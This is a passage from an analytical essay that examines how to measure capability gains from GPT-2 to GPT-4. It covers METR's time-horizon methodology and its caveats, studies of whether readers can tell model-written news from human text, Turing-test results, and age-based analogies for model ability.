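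To find out how long the HCAST tasks take, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the models, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people took 4 and 16 minutes, the length is 8 minutes, the square root of 4 × 16. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human time.

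METR ignored failed attempts when estimating task lengths, which probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, because people often failed more than half the time on those. Some of the failures had little to do with difficulty, because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up and moving to an easier task. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the people themselves, though METR had paid them for up to eight hours per task.

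Each model then attempted each task about eight times, using a simple program that let it run code and see the results. METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted this formula:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 1/2), and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. This is a version of item response theory that uses the time a task takes humans as its difficulty, instead of estimating difficulty from the models' scores. A program picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives a family of n similar tasks the weight of √n tasks, so that one large family can't dominate the result.

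METR's text doesn't state GPT-4's own slope, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a follow-up study from 2025, gives an average of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length. This means that the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the length doubles, which makes β about 0.87 in the formula above. With that slope and a horizon of 5.4 minutes, the curve for GPT-4 looks like this:

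| Time the task takes a person | GPT-4's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 95% |
| 1 minute | 81% |
| 5.4 minutes | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 29% |
| 1 hour | 11% |
| 8 hours | 2% |

The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. GPT-4 has an 80% chance of completing tasks of about 65 seconds, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon across the models they tested.

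The method depends on longer tasks being harder for models. This was true on average, and the logarithm of a task's length explained about 80% of the variation in success rates. One exception was an HCAST task in which people and models searched a folder of documents for a fact. When METR scrambled the file names and made the question vaguer, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of a later OpenAI model rose from 34% to 50%.

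### The short tasks

METR's first attempt at a trend used only HCAST and RE-Bench. The shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, too long for models released before 2023, so the trend had little data and wide margins of error. To extend it back to 2019, METR wrote a set of single-step tasks called Software Atomic Actions.

The tasks fall into five families. Three are multiple-choice: picking a file that fits a description, deciding which team should look into an alert, and deciding how to respond to a request. In the other two, the model fills in a word of code or solves a simple arithmetic problem. One file question, which takes a person about 3 seconds, is to pick the shell script from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. Another is to pick the file most likely to contain a password from options that include credentials.txt and main.py.

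Kwa and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing tasks that suited particular models, so the staff wrote 71 tasks before testing any model on them. They then dropped the five that more than one person had failed. They also used a separate set of tasks to develop the models' prompt, which contained worked examples.

METR staff did the timing, with three or four people attempting each task. The setup for longer tasks adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds of overhead, which is too much when a task takes 2 seconds, so they built a web application with a more precise timer. It started after the person had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. The times range from about 1 second to 30 seconds, with most between 2 and 15.

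### The four horizons

The horizons below come from McCreary's *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's original dataset. METR's publications also give 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and round GPT-2's horizon to 2 seconds. The success rates are from Kwa and colleagues.

| Model | Short tasks | HCAST | 50% horizon | Increase over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | not run, counted as 0 | 2.4 seconds | |
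| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 8.9 seconds | 3.7x |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 36.3 seconds | 4.1x |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 23% | 5.4 minutes | 8.9x |

None of the four completed any RE-Bench problem. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the time horizon grew by a factor of 135, which is 7.1 doublings or 2.1 orders of magnitude. METR's 95% interval for GPT-4 runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, so even if GPT-2's 2.4 seconds were exact, the increase could be from about 60x to 260x.

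The length of tasks the models could complete doubled every 6.9 months on average over the 49 months between the announcements of GPT-2 and GPT-4. METR's trend for 2019 to 2025, which includes many later models, has almost the same doubling time, about seven months.

The horizon rose 3.7-fold (0.6 orders of magnitude) from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 36-fold (1.6 orders of magnitude) from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although physical compute grew by nearly the same factor in both steps. Better methods and post-training, which GPT-4 had and GPT-3 mostly lacked, account for some of the difference.

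In the transcripts, the model that METR used for GPT-3 often couldn't write a command in the required format, so it could hardly start an HCAST task. GPT-4 could run commands but handled setbacks badly. METR's team sorted 31 failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and in 12 of them the model kept repeating an action that had already failed. In eight others it gave up early.

### Stand-ins and missing scores

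OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time METR ran its tests, so METR substituted davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI described as performing equally well. METR plotted them at the release dates of the originals. Davinci-002 came out in August 2023, three years after GPT-3, and may differ from it in ways that matter on these tasks. Any such difference would change how the 135x increase divides into steps, but not the total, because METR tested GPT-2 itself and the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

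GPT-2 could not run on the longer tasks because METR's agent program needs more text than the model can take in at once. METR counted these tasks as failures because the much stronger davinci-002 had scored zero on them. Kwa and colleagues report that removing these assumed failures had a negligible effect on their results.

A measured zero on HCAST is also weak evidence of what GPT-3 could do, since a model that can't format a command fails one-minute and eight-hour tasks alike. METR put most of its prompting effort into two later models and describes its scores as reasonable lower bounds. A program tailored to davinci-002 might have enabled it to complete a few of the easiest tasks.

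The horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 therefore rest almost entirely on 66 short questions. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong essay, argues that horizons may add little information beyond a benchmark score. The essay is mainly about 2025 models, for which METR had only 14 tasks one to four hours long, but the objection applies more strongly to the early models. GPT-2's horizon of 2.4 seconds is close to a conversion of its 40% score into units of time.

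METR's follow-up partly supports the objection. It recalculated the horizons using only each model's overall score and the average slope, and the results were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two. One reply to the essay conceded that the measurements are noisy and easy to game but held that the conclusion of exponential progress is hard to attack. For the early models, a horizon has an advantage over a percentage because it can be compared with GPT-4's horizon, provided that the same formula holds for tasks lasting from seconds to hours.

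### The effect of guessing

METR's formula doesn't account for lucky guesses, so its predicted chance of success on long multiple-choice tasks falls towards zero instead of 25%. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but say it affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change their results. That is fair for a trend over six years, but an error in GPT-2's horizon matters more when measuring the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

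We can put a rough limit on the error by supposing that all 66 short tasks had four options. With the same correction as for MMLU, GPT-2's score of 40% would then mean that it knew 20% of the answers. At METR's average slope, that drop shortens GPT-2's horizon by a factor of 3.1, to about 0.8 seconds, and makes the jump to GPT-4 roughly 420x. The true effect must be smaller, because two of the five families require the model to write its own answer.

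METR's backward projection is a rough check that doesn't use the short tasks. On HCAST and RE-Bench alone, horizons doubled every 172 days between 2023 and 2025. Extending that trend back from GPT-4's 5.4 minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.8 seconds, a third of the measured value. The match with the guessing calculation is partly a coincidence, and METR considers the difference between the two trends within the margin of error. Still, both calculations suggest that 2.4 seconds is more likely too long than too short.

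### The gap between seconds and minutes

METR has few tasks between the short set, which ends at 30 seconds, and the bulk of HCAST, which begins at around 4 minutes. GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds is inside this gap, and GPT-4's is just beyond it. Kwa and colleagues note that the success rate drops sharply from one set to the other and that the gap limits how well they can measure horizons in this range.

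GPT-3.5 completed 95% of the short tasks and 1% of the HCAST tasks. METR hardly tested tasks of around a minute, so its estimate for that range relies on the formula. In a simplified version where every short task takes 5 seconds and every HCAST task takes 30 minutes, the curve through those two scores crosses 50% at about 50 seconds, fairly close to METR's estimate of 36 seconds. If GPT-3.5 had scored 98% on the short tasks, the crossing point would move to 74 seconds, even if its performance on tasks of around a minute were the same.

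The sets also differ in the skills they require. On a short task the model answers one question, while on HCAST it has to plan, run commands and recover from errors. A model can therefore fail a two-minute HCAST task for lack of skills that the 20-second questions don't test. The 8.9x step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 depends on how a smooth curve joins these two kinds of work, and it is the least certain of the three steps.

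METR also timed the sets differently. For the short tasks, it excluded time spent reading the general instructions, but the HCAST times include it. After watching recordings of 50 attempts, METR estimated that on the 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Subtracting that share from GPT-4's 5.4 minutes leaves 1.4 to 4 minutes and reduces the jump from GPT-2 to between 34x and 101x.

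The horizons also depend on whose times are used. METR gave five problems from one of its software projects to hired contractors and to the staff who maintained the project, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on the problems both groups did. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. GPT-4's horizon is based on the time a capable newcomer needs, and it would be much shorter if it were based on people who already knew the material. GPT-2's horizon would probably stay about the same, because the short tasks need almost no background knowledge.

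### The revision of January 2026

In January 2026 METR released a second version of its measurements, called Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others, some of which had confusing instructions or faulty scoring. This raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a program developed by the UK AI Security Institute.

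GPT-4's horizon fell by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. The fall must come from the change of tasks and from chance, not from the new software, because METR had run this model on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew it. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell further, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, so the estimates for the two versions are now almost the same.

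METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because doing so would have required major changes to the program that lets a model use tools. To estimate the trend since 2019, it combined the old values for these three models with the new values for later ones. The resulting doubling time is 196 days, the same as before, though the points fit a straight line slightly less well. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because three of the points are the same in both versions.

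| GPT-4's horizon | Increase over GPT-3.5 | Increase over GPT-2 | Doublings since GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 minutes (original) | 8.9x | 135x | 7.1 |
| 3.5 minutes (Time Horizon 1.1) | 5.8x | 88x | 6.5 |

The 88x figure compares GPT-4's result on the new tasks with GPT-2's result on the old ones. The new tasks probably wouldn't have changed GPT-2's result, because the new version still has 66 short tasks and almost all of the added tasks are far too long for GPT-2. GPT-3.5's horizon is more doubtful, because a slightly different score on the easiest HCAST tasks would have changed it.

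GPT-4's interval in the new version implies an increase of 40x to 170x over GPT-2, so the revision is well within the uncertainty of the original estimate. The revision also shows that the choice of tasks can shift a horizon by a third or more. Kwa and colleagues say they are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon, because a batch of unusually hard tasks would lower every model's result together. This reasoning applies less to the comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-4, because their horizons depend on largely different tasks.

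METR corrected a statistical mistake two months later. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that METR's program had been penalizing steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. For weak models, this tended to make the 50% horizon too short, because most tasks are longer than such a model's horizon, and a flatter curve fitted to its low scores on those tasks reaches 50% at a shorter length. The correction changed the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If it moved GPT-4's, the new value is probably a little above 3.5 minutes. METR refitted the curves only for GPT-4 and later models, so GPT-2's horizon of 2.4 seconds still includes the effect of the penalty.

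The same analysis estimated that about 80% of individual human times for the longer tasks were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. These errors had little effect on the 50% horizons of models as early as GPT-4, because many errors in both directions average out.

### Other kinds of task

All of METR's tasks are in software, research and related fields. Its 2025 follow-up applied the same formula to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and whatever human completion times were available. For some mathematics problems, researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself. METR also corrected for guessing.

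The results, mostly for models released after GPT-4, varied widely between fields. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, mathematics and science questions, though they grew at similar rates. Tesla's driving software improved more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. The length of a video hardly affected how often models answered questions about it correctly, so a horizon had no clear meaning for that task.

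Differences between fields affect the jump only if they vary from model to model, because a constant ratio would cancel when one horizon is divided by another. They sometimes do vary. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench and 8.6 minutes on METR's own tasks, while a stronger model from 2024 had a slightly longer horizon on SWE-bench than on METR's tasks. Much of this discrepancy comes from the human times, which on SWE-bench are software engineers' estimates for someone familiar with the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems that the benchmark lists as taking less than 15 minutes.

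Two studies by other researchers applied METR's method to hacking skills and extended the trend back to 2019, when GPT-2 was released. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used METR's formula on 552 tasks from five collections, ranging from half-second command-line questions to hacking contests that took the fastest team 25 hours. He tested the full-size GPT-2, the same stand-in for GPT-3, and gpt-3.5-turbo. He had to leave out GPT-4 because it was no longer publicly available, so his results don't include a direct figure for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He found that horizons doubled about every five months between 2019 and 2025.

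Peters calls the work a rough research note, and its early data points are less reliable than METR's. He gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a score of zero on all 190 hacking-contest tasks without running them, and each model had a single attempt at each remaining task. He estimated most of the human times with help from an AI model. Extending the trend back from the 6-minute horizon of the best 2025 models, at one doubling every five months, also gives GPT-2 a strangely short horizon of about 0.03 seconds, far below the shortest task in the collection.

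The only times from real contests were those of the first team to solve each problem. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that these are the fastest times, not an expert's typical time. Peters agreed and said this could explain much of why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's, since he had used those times as a guide when estimating the other times.

The estimated doubling time also depends on which date is used for GPT-2. METR uses February 2019, when OpenAI announced the model, while Peters uses November 2019, when OpenAI released the full version. With the later date, METR's time horizons for GPT-2 and GPT-4 would imply a doubling every 5.7 months instead of every 6.9.

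The later study found a much slower rate. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research, working with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Over the 49 months between the announcements of GPT-2 and GPT-4, Peters's rate would produce an increase of about 890x, and Lyptus's 9.8-month rate an increase of 32x. Even 32x is probably too high, because the 9.8-month average includes the faster growth after 2024.

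## Whether people can tell the models' text from human text

GPT-2 became famous for its prose, and a program can't check whether a news story is convincing, so researchers have tested GPT-2 and its successors by asking people to judge their writing. Once readers can't tell a model's text from a person's, a better model can hardly improve the result.

### Three kinds of test

Researchers use three designs, and a score at chance means something different in each.

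In a credibility test, readers rate how much they believe a text, usually without any hint that a machine may have written it. The useful baseline is the rating that similar readers give a real article, rather than the score from random answers, which would average near the middle of the scale whatever the text. If a model's story matches the real article's rating, readers trust the two equally, though they might still have identified the machine's text if asked to look for it.

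In a detection test, readers see a mixture of human and machine texts and guess which is which. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50%, and so does calling every text human. A score of 50% means that readers got nothing useful out of the text, either because there was nothing to find or because they failed to find it. The correction for guessing on MMLU also works here:

Share of texts recognized = (accuracy − 50%) ÷ 50%

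An accuracy of 60%, for example, is what readers would get if they recognized one text in five and guessed the rest.

The third design is the Turing test, a live conversation with a hidden partner. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), a study of several variants, describes the classic version, in which a judge questions one person and one machine by text and must pick which is human. A machine picked half the time is indistinguishable from a person. Recent studies often use a simpler version in which each judge talks to one partner, either a person or a machine. In this version, a machine matches people only if judges call it human as often as they do real people. That is about two-thirds of the time in these studies, rather than always, because judges are suspicious and take many real people for machines.

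### Credibility ratings for GPT-2

OpenAI collected the early evidence on GPT-2 when it released the full model in November 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) included experiments by Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Miles McCain. They gave three sizes of GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Each model wrote 20 continuations, and they picked the three or four most readable.

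Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions scored around 75%, statistically the same as the real article, and one story from the 774-million version scored higher than that article.

The researchers had discarded more than four-fifths of what the models wrote, which favors a model with uneven output. Suppose a weak model produces a passable story one time in ten and a strong model one time in two. The chance of finding at least one passable story among 20 is 88% for the weak model and practically 100% for the strong one, so selection hides most of the fivefold difference in reliability. The news story about unicorns that OpenAI used to showcase GPT-2 had also taken ten tries.

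Kreps and McCain then repeated the experiment without choosing the stories by hand. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. The researchers recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each person one story. Readers gave it separate ratings from 1 to 4 for how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers converted the sum to a scale from 1 to 10.

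| Version of GPT-2 | Mean credibility (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The smallest version did significantly worse than the other two, whose scores were too close to separate with 200 readers each. The scores span 0.84 points, less than one reader's score changes when their answer to one of the three questions moves by one step. The largest model's advantage was mostly in its best stories. Nineteen readers gave it full marks on all three questions, against 14 for the middle version. Hand-picking from 20 tries should favor the model whose best stories are better, but the first experiment also found no clear difference between these two versions.

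Readers' comments on the stories explain why the ratings moved so little. Many said that they couldn't follow a logical thread, and one noticed that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. But others excused the errors they noticed because the story sounded plausible. Solaiman and colleagues report that accuracy varied more between model sizes than believability or clarity did, and that believability mattered more to readers. A rating that depends little on accuracy will miss much of what improves as a model grows. Several readers called their story fake news, but none said that a machine had written it, a possibility that doesn't seem to have occurred to them in 2019.

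Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) later published these experiments, along with another on immigration news, in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*. They concluded that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" machine text from human text. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments measured how credible readers found the stories, and a reader can find a story credible and still be able to tell that a machine wrote it.

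The immigration experiment shows that a model's credibility score would change with the politics of the readers, even if its text stayed the same. The researchers took stories from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the right-leaning Fox News and the Associated Press, and showed people the original, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a warning that a machine had written it. In their summary of the work, Kreps and colleagues report that Democrats found the original Huffington Post story more credible and Republicans the original Fox story, though neither story carried the outlet's name. Republicans readily accepted the warning on the Huffington Post story, but the warning made no difference to Democrats reading the Fox story, because they already hardly believed it.

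### The detection test for GPT-3

For GPT-3, OpenAI asked readers whether news articles were written by a person or a model. The team took 25 headlines and subheadings from the news site Newser and had models of several sizes write the articles. Each prompt included three earlier news articles to show the model what kind of text to produce. The real articles averaged 215 words and the models' about 200. A program chose and formatted the models' output.

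About 80 Americans took the quiz for each model, and roughly half the articles in each quiz were real. Participants rated each article on a five-step scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. OpenAI excluded the "I don't know" answers when calculating accuracy. To check that participants were paying attention, the team included a deliberately bad control model, which had 160 million parameters, saw no example articles and picked its words more randomly. The last column below is corrected for guessing.

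| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Share recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately weak control | 160 million | 86% | 72% |
| Smallest GPT-3 | 125 million | 76% | 52% |
| GPT-3 close to GPT-2's size | 1.3 billion | 62% | 24% |
| Second-largest GPT-3 | 13 billion | 55% | 10% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52% | 4% |

This table comes closer than the credibility ratings to measuring the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, because it includes the 1.3-billion-parameter stand-in for GPT-2 and all the models except the control ran under the same conditions. Readers recognized about a quarter of the stand-in's articles and almost none of GPT-3's. Readers' accuracy didn't fall steadily with model size. It was 61% for a model with 350 million parameters and 68% for one twice that size, so differences of a few points between models of similar size mean little.

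The result for GPT-3 held for longer articles. OpenAI repeated the test with 12 Reuters stories averaging 569 words and GPT-3 versions of about 500 words. Accuracy was again 52%, compared with 88% for the control model. Participants also spent more time on the articles from larger models, so carelessness doesn't explain their lower accuracy on these.

By GPT-3, the test had nearly run out of room to measure improvement. OpenAI had 80 people judge 25 articles each, or about 2,000 judgments per model, which gave an interval of 49% to 54% for GPT-3. To reliably distinguish an accuracy of 52% from one of 51%, researchers would need roughly 40,000 judgments per model, or 1,600 participants. If OpenAI had run the same test on GPT-4, its articles could have been far better informed and better argued than GPT-3's, and participants' accuracy could still have been 50%, which is within GPT-3's margin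 of error.

Accuracy can fall below 50% if readers find machine text more human than text written by people, as happened with individual GPT-3 articles. Only 12% of judgments were correct for its story about a split in the United Methodist Church, compared with 61% for its least convincing article, about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and a tuxedo. If accuracy kept falling below 50%, it would mean that the text fitted readers' idea of human writing better than actual human writing did, not that it was getting closer to human writing.

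### Marking the errors in GPT-2, GPT-3 and human text

Even when readers score at chance, the text may still differ from human writing. Solaiman and colleagues trained a classifier that identified text from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, though it too did better on text from smaller models. People can also find differences if they look for something more specific than whether a machine wrote the text.

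In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), Dou, Forbes and colleagues asked people to mark errors in paragraphs written by models and by humans. They gave each model the first sentences of news articles from January 2020, which GPT-3 couldn't have seen in training, and had it continue them for 80 to 145 tokens. The models were GPT-3, two sizes of GPT-2, and Grover, which has GPT-2's design and size but was trained on news. The human paragraphs came from the real articles. Annotators didn't know where a paragraph came from. They highlighted each problem, chose one of ten types, such as incoherence, repetition or bad math, and wrote down what was wrong.

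The team paid each worker $40 to take a training course and accepted only those who scored at least 90 out of 100 on the final test. Ten workers then read each paragraph, partly because a single reader misses most of what the others see. Depending on the type of error, one worker marked only 2% to 35% of the words that the other nine marked between them. This helps explain the results of the GPT-3 quiz, where each participant worked alone and without training.

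GPT-3 continued a sentence about the long-rumored Apple car by writing that Apple was developing a Lincoln Navigator and had hired Burberry's head of product design. The Navigator is an existing car from another manufacturer, and a fashion designer would be an odd choice for the job. The sentences are fluent, so a hurried reader could easily miss these problems.

Dividing the number of marks by the number of readings gives a simple comparison:

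| Source of the paragraph | Marks per reading |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 4.6 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 3.8 |
| Grover, 1.5 billion | 3.8 |
| GPT-3, same settings as the others | 3.0 |
| GPT-3, best settings | 2.7 |
| People | 2.9 |

For two reasons, it is wrong to conclude from this measure that GPT-3 had closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the full GPT-2 and human writers, or that it had overtaken human writers with the best settings.

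Two of the ten types cover claims the annotators would need to look up and technical terms they didn't know, which aren't errors. Annotators marked these most often in human text, because real news is full of names, dates and figures. Counting them as errors makes the human paragraphs look worse than they are.

The other reason is that readers who look for errors in good text find some that aren't there. One of the researchers checked 160 marks by hand, half from GPT-3 at its best settings and half from human text. Weighted by how common each type was, about 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were genuine errors, but only 9% of those on human text. The two sources had similar numbers of apparent errors, so GPT-3's paragraphs had around five times as many real ones. The estimate is rough, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from one reader's taste. Dou and colleagues suspect that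 an even larger share of the marks on GPT-2's text were genuine. If so, the raw counts also understate GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2.

Incoherence, factual mistakes and breaches of common sense became rarer from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but grammar, arithmetic and sticking to the subject of the opening sentence improved little or not at all. The smallest GPT-2 contradicted itself least, because its paragraphs were so incoherent that they rarely made a clear claim. GPT-2 repeated individual words, while GPT-3 kept returning to one topic and restating the same idea. The size of the jump in total errors depends on how each type is weighted.

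The settings that determine how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities mattered about as much as scale. When Dou and colleagues always took GPT-3's most probable token, a larger share of its text had errors than for the full GPT-2, which has less than a hundredth of the parameters. When they also lowered the probability of words GPT-3 had already used, the apparent errors fell to the human level. They varied the settings only for GPT-3, so the fair comparison is the one at equal settings, and it is unknown how much better settings would have improved GPT-2's text.

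The Scarecrow method comes closest to a like-for-like comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by human judgment. It covers only single paragraphs of news and predates GPT-4.

### GPT-4 in the Turing test

The evidence on GPT-4 comes mainly from conversations. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used a public online game in which visitors chatted with a hidden partner and then decided whether it was a person. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, real people and ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a therapist by turning the user's sentences back into questions. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reports their follow-up, a randomized experiment with five-minute conversations. They preregistered it, meaning that they fixed their plan before collecting the data.

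| Study | Hidden partner | Judged human |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 20% |
| 2023 | ELIZA | 22% |
| 2023 | Real people | 66% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% |
| 2024 | ELIZA | 22% |
| 2024 | Real people | 67% |

Jones and Bergen described their 2024 result as the first robust demonstration of a machine passing a two-player Turing test. GPT-4 passed in the sense that judges did no better than chance at recognizing it as a machine. But judges called real people human 13 percentage points more often than they called GPT-4 human, so it did not meet the stricter criterion of being as convincing as a person.

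ELIZA, a program with no knowledge and a handful of rules, fools about 20% of judges, so a model's pass rate should be compared with that baseline. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, scored about the same as ELIZA in 2023. It knew far more than ELIZA, so the test can't be measuring knowledge. When explaining their judgments, players mostly cited their partner's writing style (35%) and social and emotional manner (27%).

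Style and manner are also what a prompt can change most easily. A developer can tell GPT-4 what sort of person to play and how to write, which changes how often it passes without changing its abilities. The 49.7% pass rate came from the prompt that did best in the 2023 game. Picking the best of several prompts after the fact raises the score, just as picking the best of several stories does. If researchers tried ten prompts in 50 games each, and every prompt had a true pass rate of 40%, chance would scatter the results by about 7 points in either direction, and the highest would average around 51%. The preregistered experiment is better protected against this problem, and its result was slightly higher, so luck alone can't explain GPT-4's performance in 2023.

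Judges in a Turing test can ask awkward questions, but people who read a finished transcript cannot. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* reports a study in which a new group of people and, separately, AI models read transcripts of completed tests. GPT-4 was judged more human than the real participants, whereas the judges who held the conversations had ranked the real participants higher.

### Judges who know the models

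Players in the 2023 game did better the more they knew about language models and the more games they had played. Solaiman and colleagues cite two 2019 studies in which practice or a tool helped people detect earlier machine text. In one, Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as random guessing, while university students who had first worked through examples as a group did much better. In the other, untrained readers got 54% right by eye and 72% with a tool that highlighted improbable words.

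By 2025 many people had years of practice with text from language models. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired annotators to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by people or by OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The majority vote of the five annotators who often used language models in their own writing was wrong on one article. These five had no special training, and they did better than most automatic detectors even when the researchers had paraphrased the machine text or tried to make it sound more human.

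A majority vote of five readers can be much more accurate than one reader. If the five made their mistakes independently, each would need to be right only about 93% of the time for the majority to be wrong once in 300. Participants in the GPT-3 quiz were right only 52% of the time, and a majority of five such people would be right about 54% of the time.

The expert readers relied heavily on particular words, and also on subtler features that automatic detectors have trouble assessing. These habits probably come largely from post-training, which pushes a model towards one recognizable style. The original GPT-3 was a base model that imitated the news articles in its prompt, so it had no recognizable style of its own. If this is right, post-training made the models more useful but also made their text easier to detect, which would look like a step backwards if models were judged by how hard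 their text is to detect.

### Why the results don't form a curve

Converting the Turing results into accuracy puts them on the same scale as the detection tests. If half of the partners are people,

Accuracy = (share of people judged human + share of machines judged machines) ÷ 2

For GPT-4 in 2024, this is (67% + 46%) ÷ 2, or about 57%.

| Judges and task | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| US online participants, 200-word news articles, 2020 | GPT-3 close to GPT-2's size | 62% |
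| The same | GPT-3 | 52% |
| Public players, live chat, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 73% |
| The same | GPT-4, best prompt | 58% |
| Participants in a controlled experiment, five-minute chat, 2024 | GPT-4 | 57% |
| Majority of five frequent users, articles, 2025 | GPT-4o, o1-pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% |

The scores in the table are not comparable from row to row, because the researchers changed the task, the length of the text, the judges and the way they chose the output. Each of these changes moves the score by as much as a new generation of models does. Read as a single series, the table would wrongly imply that machine writing peaked in 2020 and that every later model was easier to recognize than GPT-3.

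These results can be compared safely only within a single study. GPT-3 did much better than a model of GPT-2's size in both OpenAI's quiz and Scarecrow, and GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 in the 2023 game. No study connects the two pairs, and GPT-3.5's score in conversation can't substitute for GPT-3's score on news articles. Readers recognized 24% of the articles from GPT-2's stand-in and 4% of GPT-3's, a drop of 20 points, and judges took GPT-4 for a person 30 points more often than GPT-3.5. These gains can't be added together, because a point in one test has no fixed value in the other.

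A researcher could fix part of this by showing one group of judges unselected text from all three models on the same subjects. GPT-2 is still available, Dou and colleagues published their annotated paragraphs and training material, and plenty of GPT-4's text survives. Asking judges to mark errors would be more informative than asking them to guess the author, since Scarecrow's error annotations still separated GPT-3's text from human text when guessing barely did.

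The judges would still be a problem. Readers in 2019 had never seen a machine that could write a page of news, and none of those who rated GPT-2's stories suspected that a machine had written them. Readers today have seen a lot of machine-written text and would probably catch GPT-2 far more often. Both results would be correct, and the difference would come from the readers, since GPT-2 has not changed.

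## Comparisons with children and students

To describe the jump in a sentence, people often compare each model to a child or student of a certain age. A score of 86% on MMLU or a horizon of a few minutes means little to someone who has never used the models.

### Aschenbrenner's ladder

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. He warns that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", but thinks the analogy is still informative. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, he asks what impressed people about each model at the time, and at what age a child would be impressive for doing the same thing.

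Aschenbrenner's main example for GPT-2 is a story about unicorns. OpenAI's staff wrote an opening in which scientists find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it as a news report, with a named biologist and quotations, but gave the unicorns four horns. Aschenbrenner calls this sample, the best of ten, "very-cherry-picked". He also shows a semi-coherent paragraph about the American Civil War, again the best of ten.

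As an example of how badly GPT-2 counted, he cites a test by Janelle Shane, who writes about odd AI outputs. She prompted GPT-2 to list its ten favorite animals. It gave only eight entries, including "Cockatiel with scales" and "Zebra and many other pea bugs". A four-year-old might also lose count before ten, but would probably name real animals.

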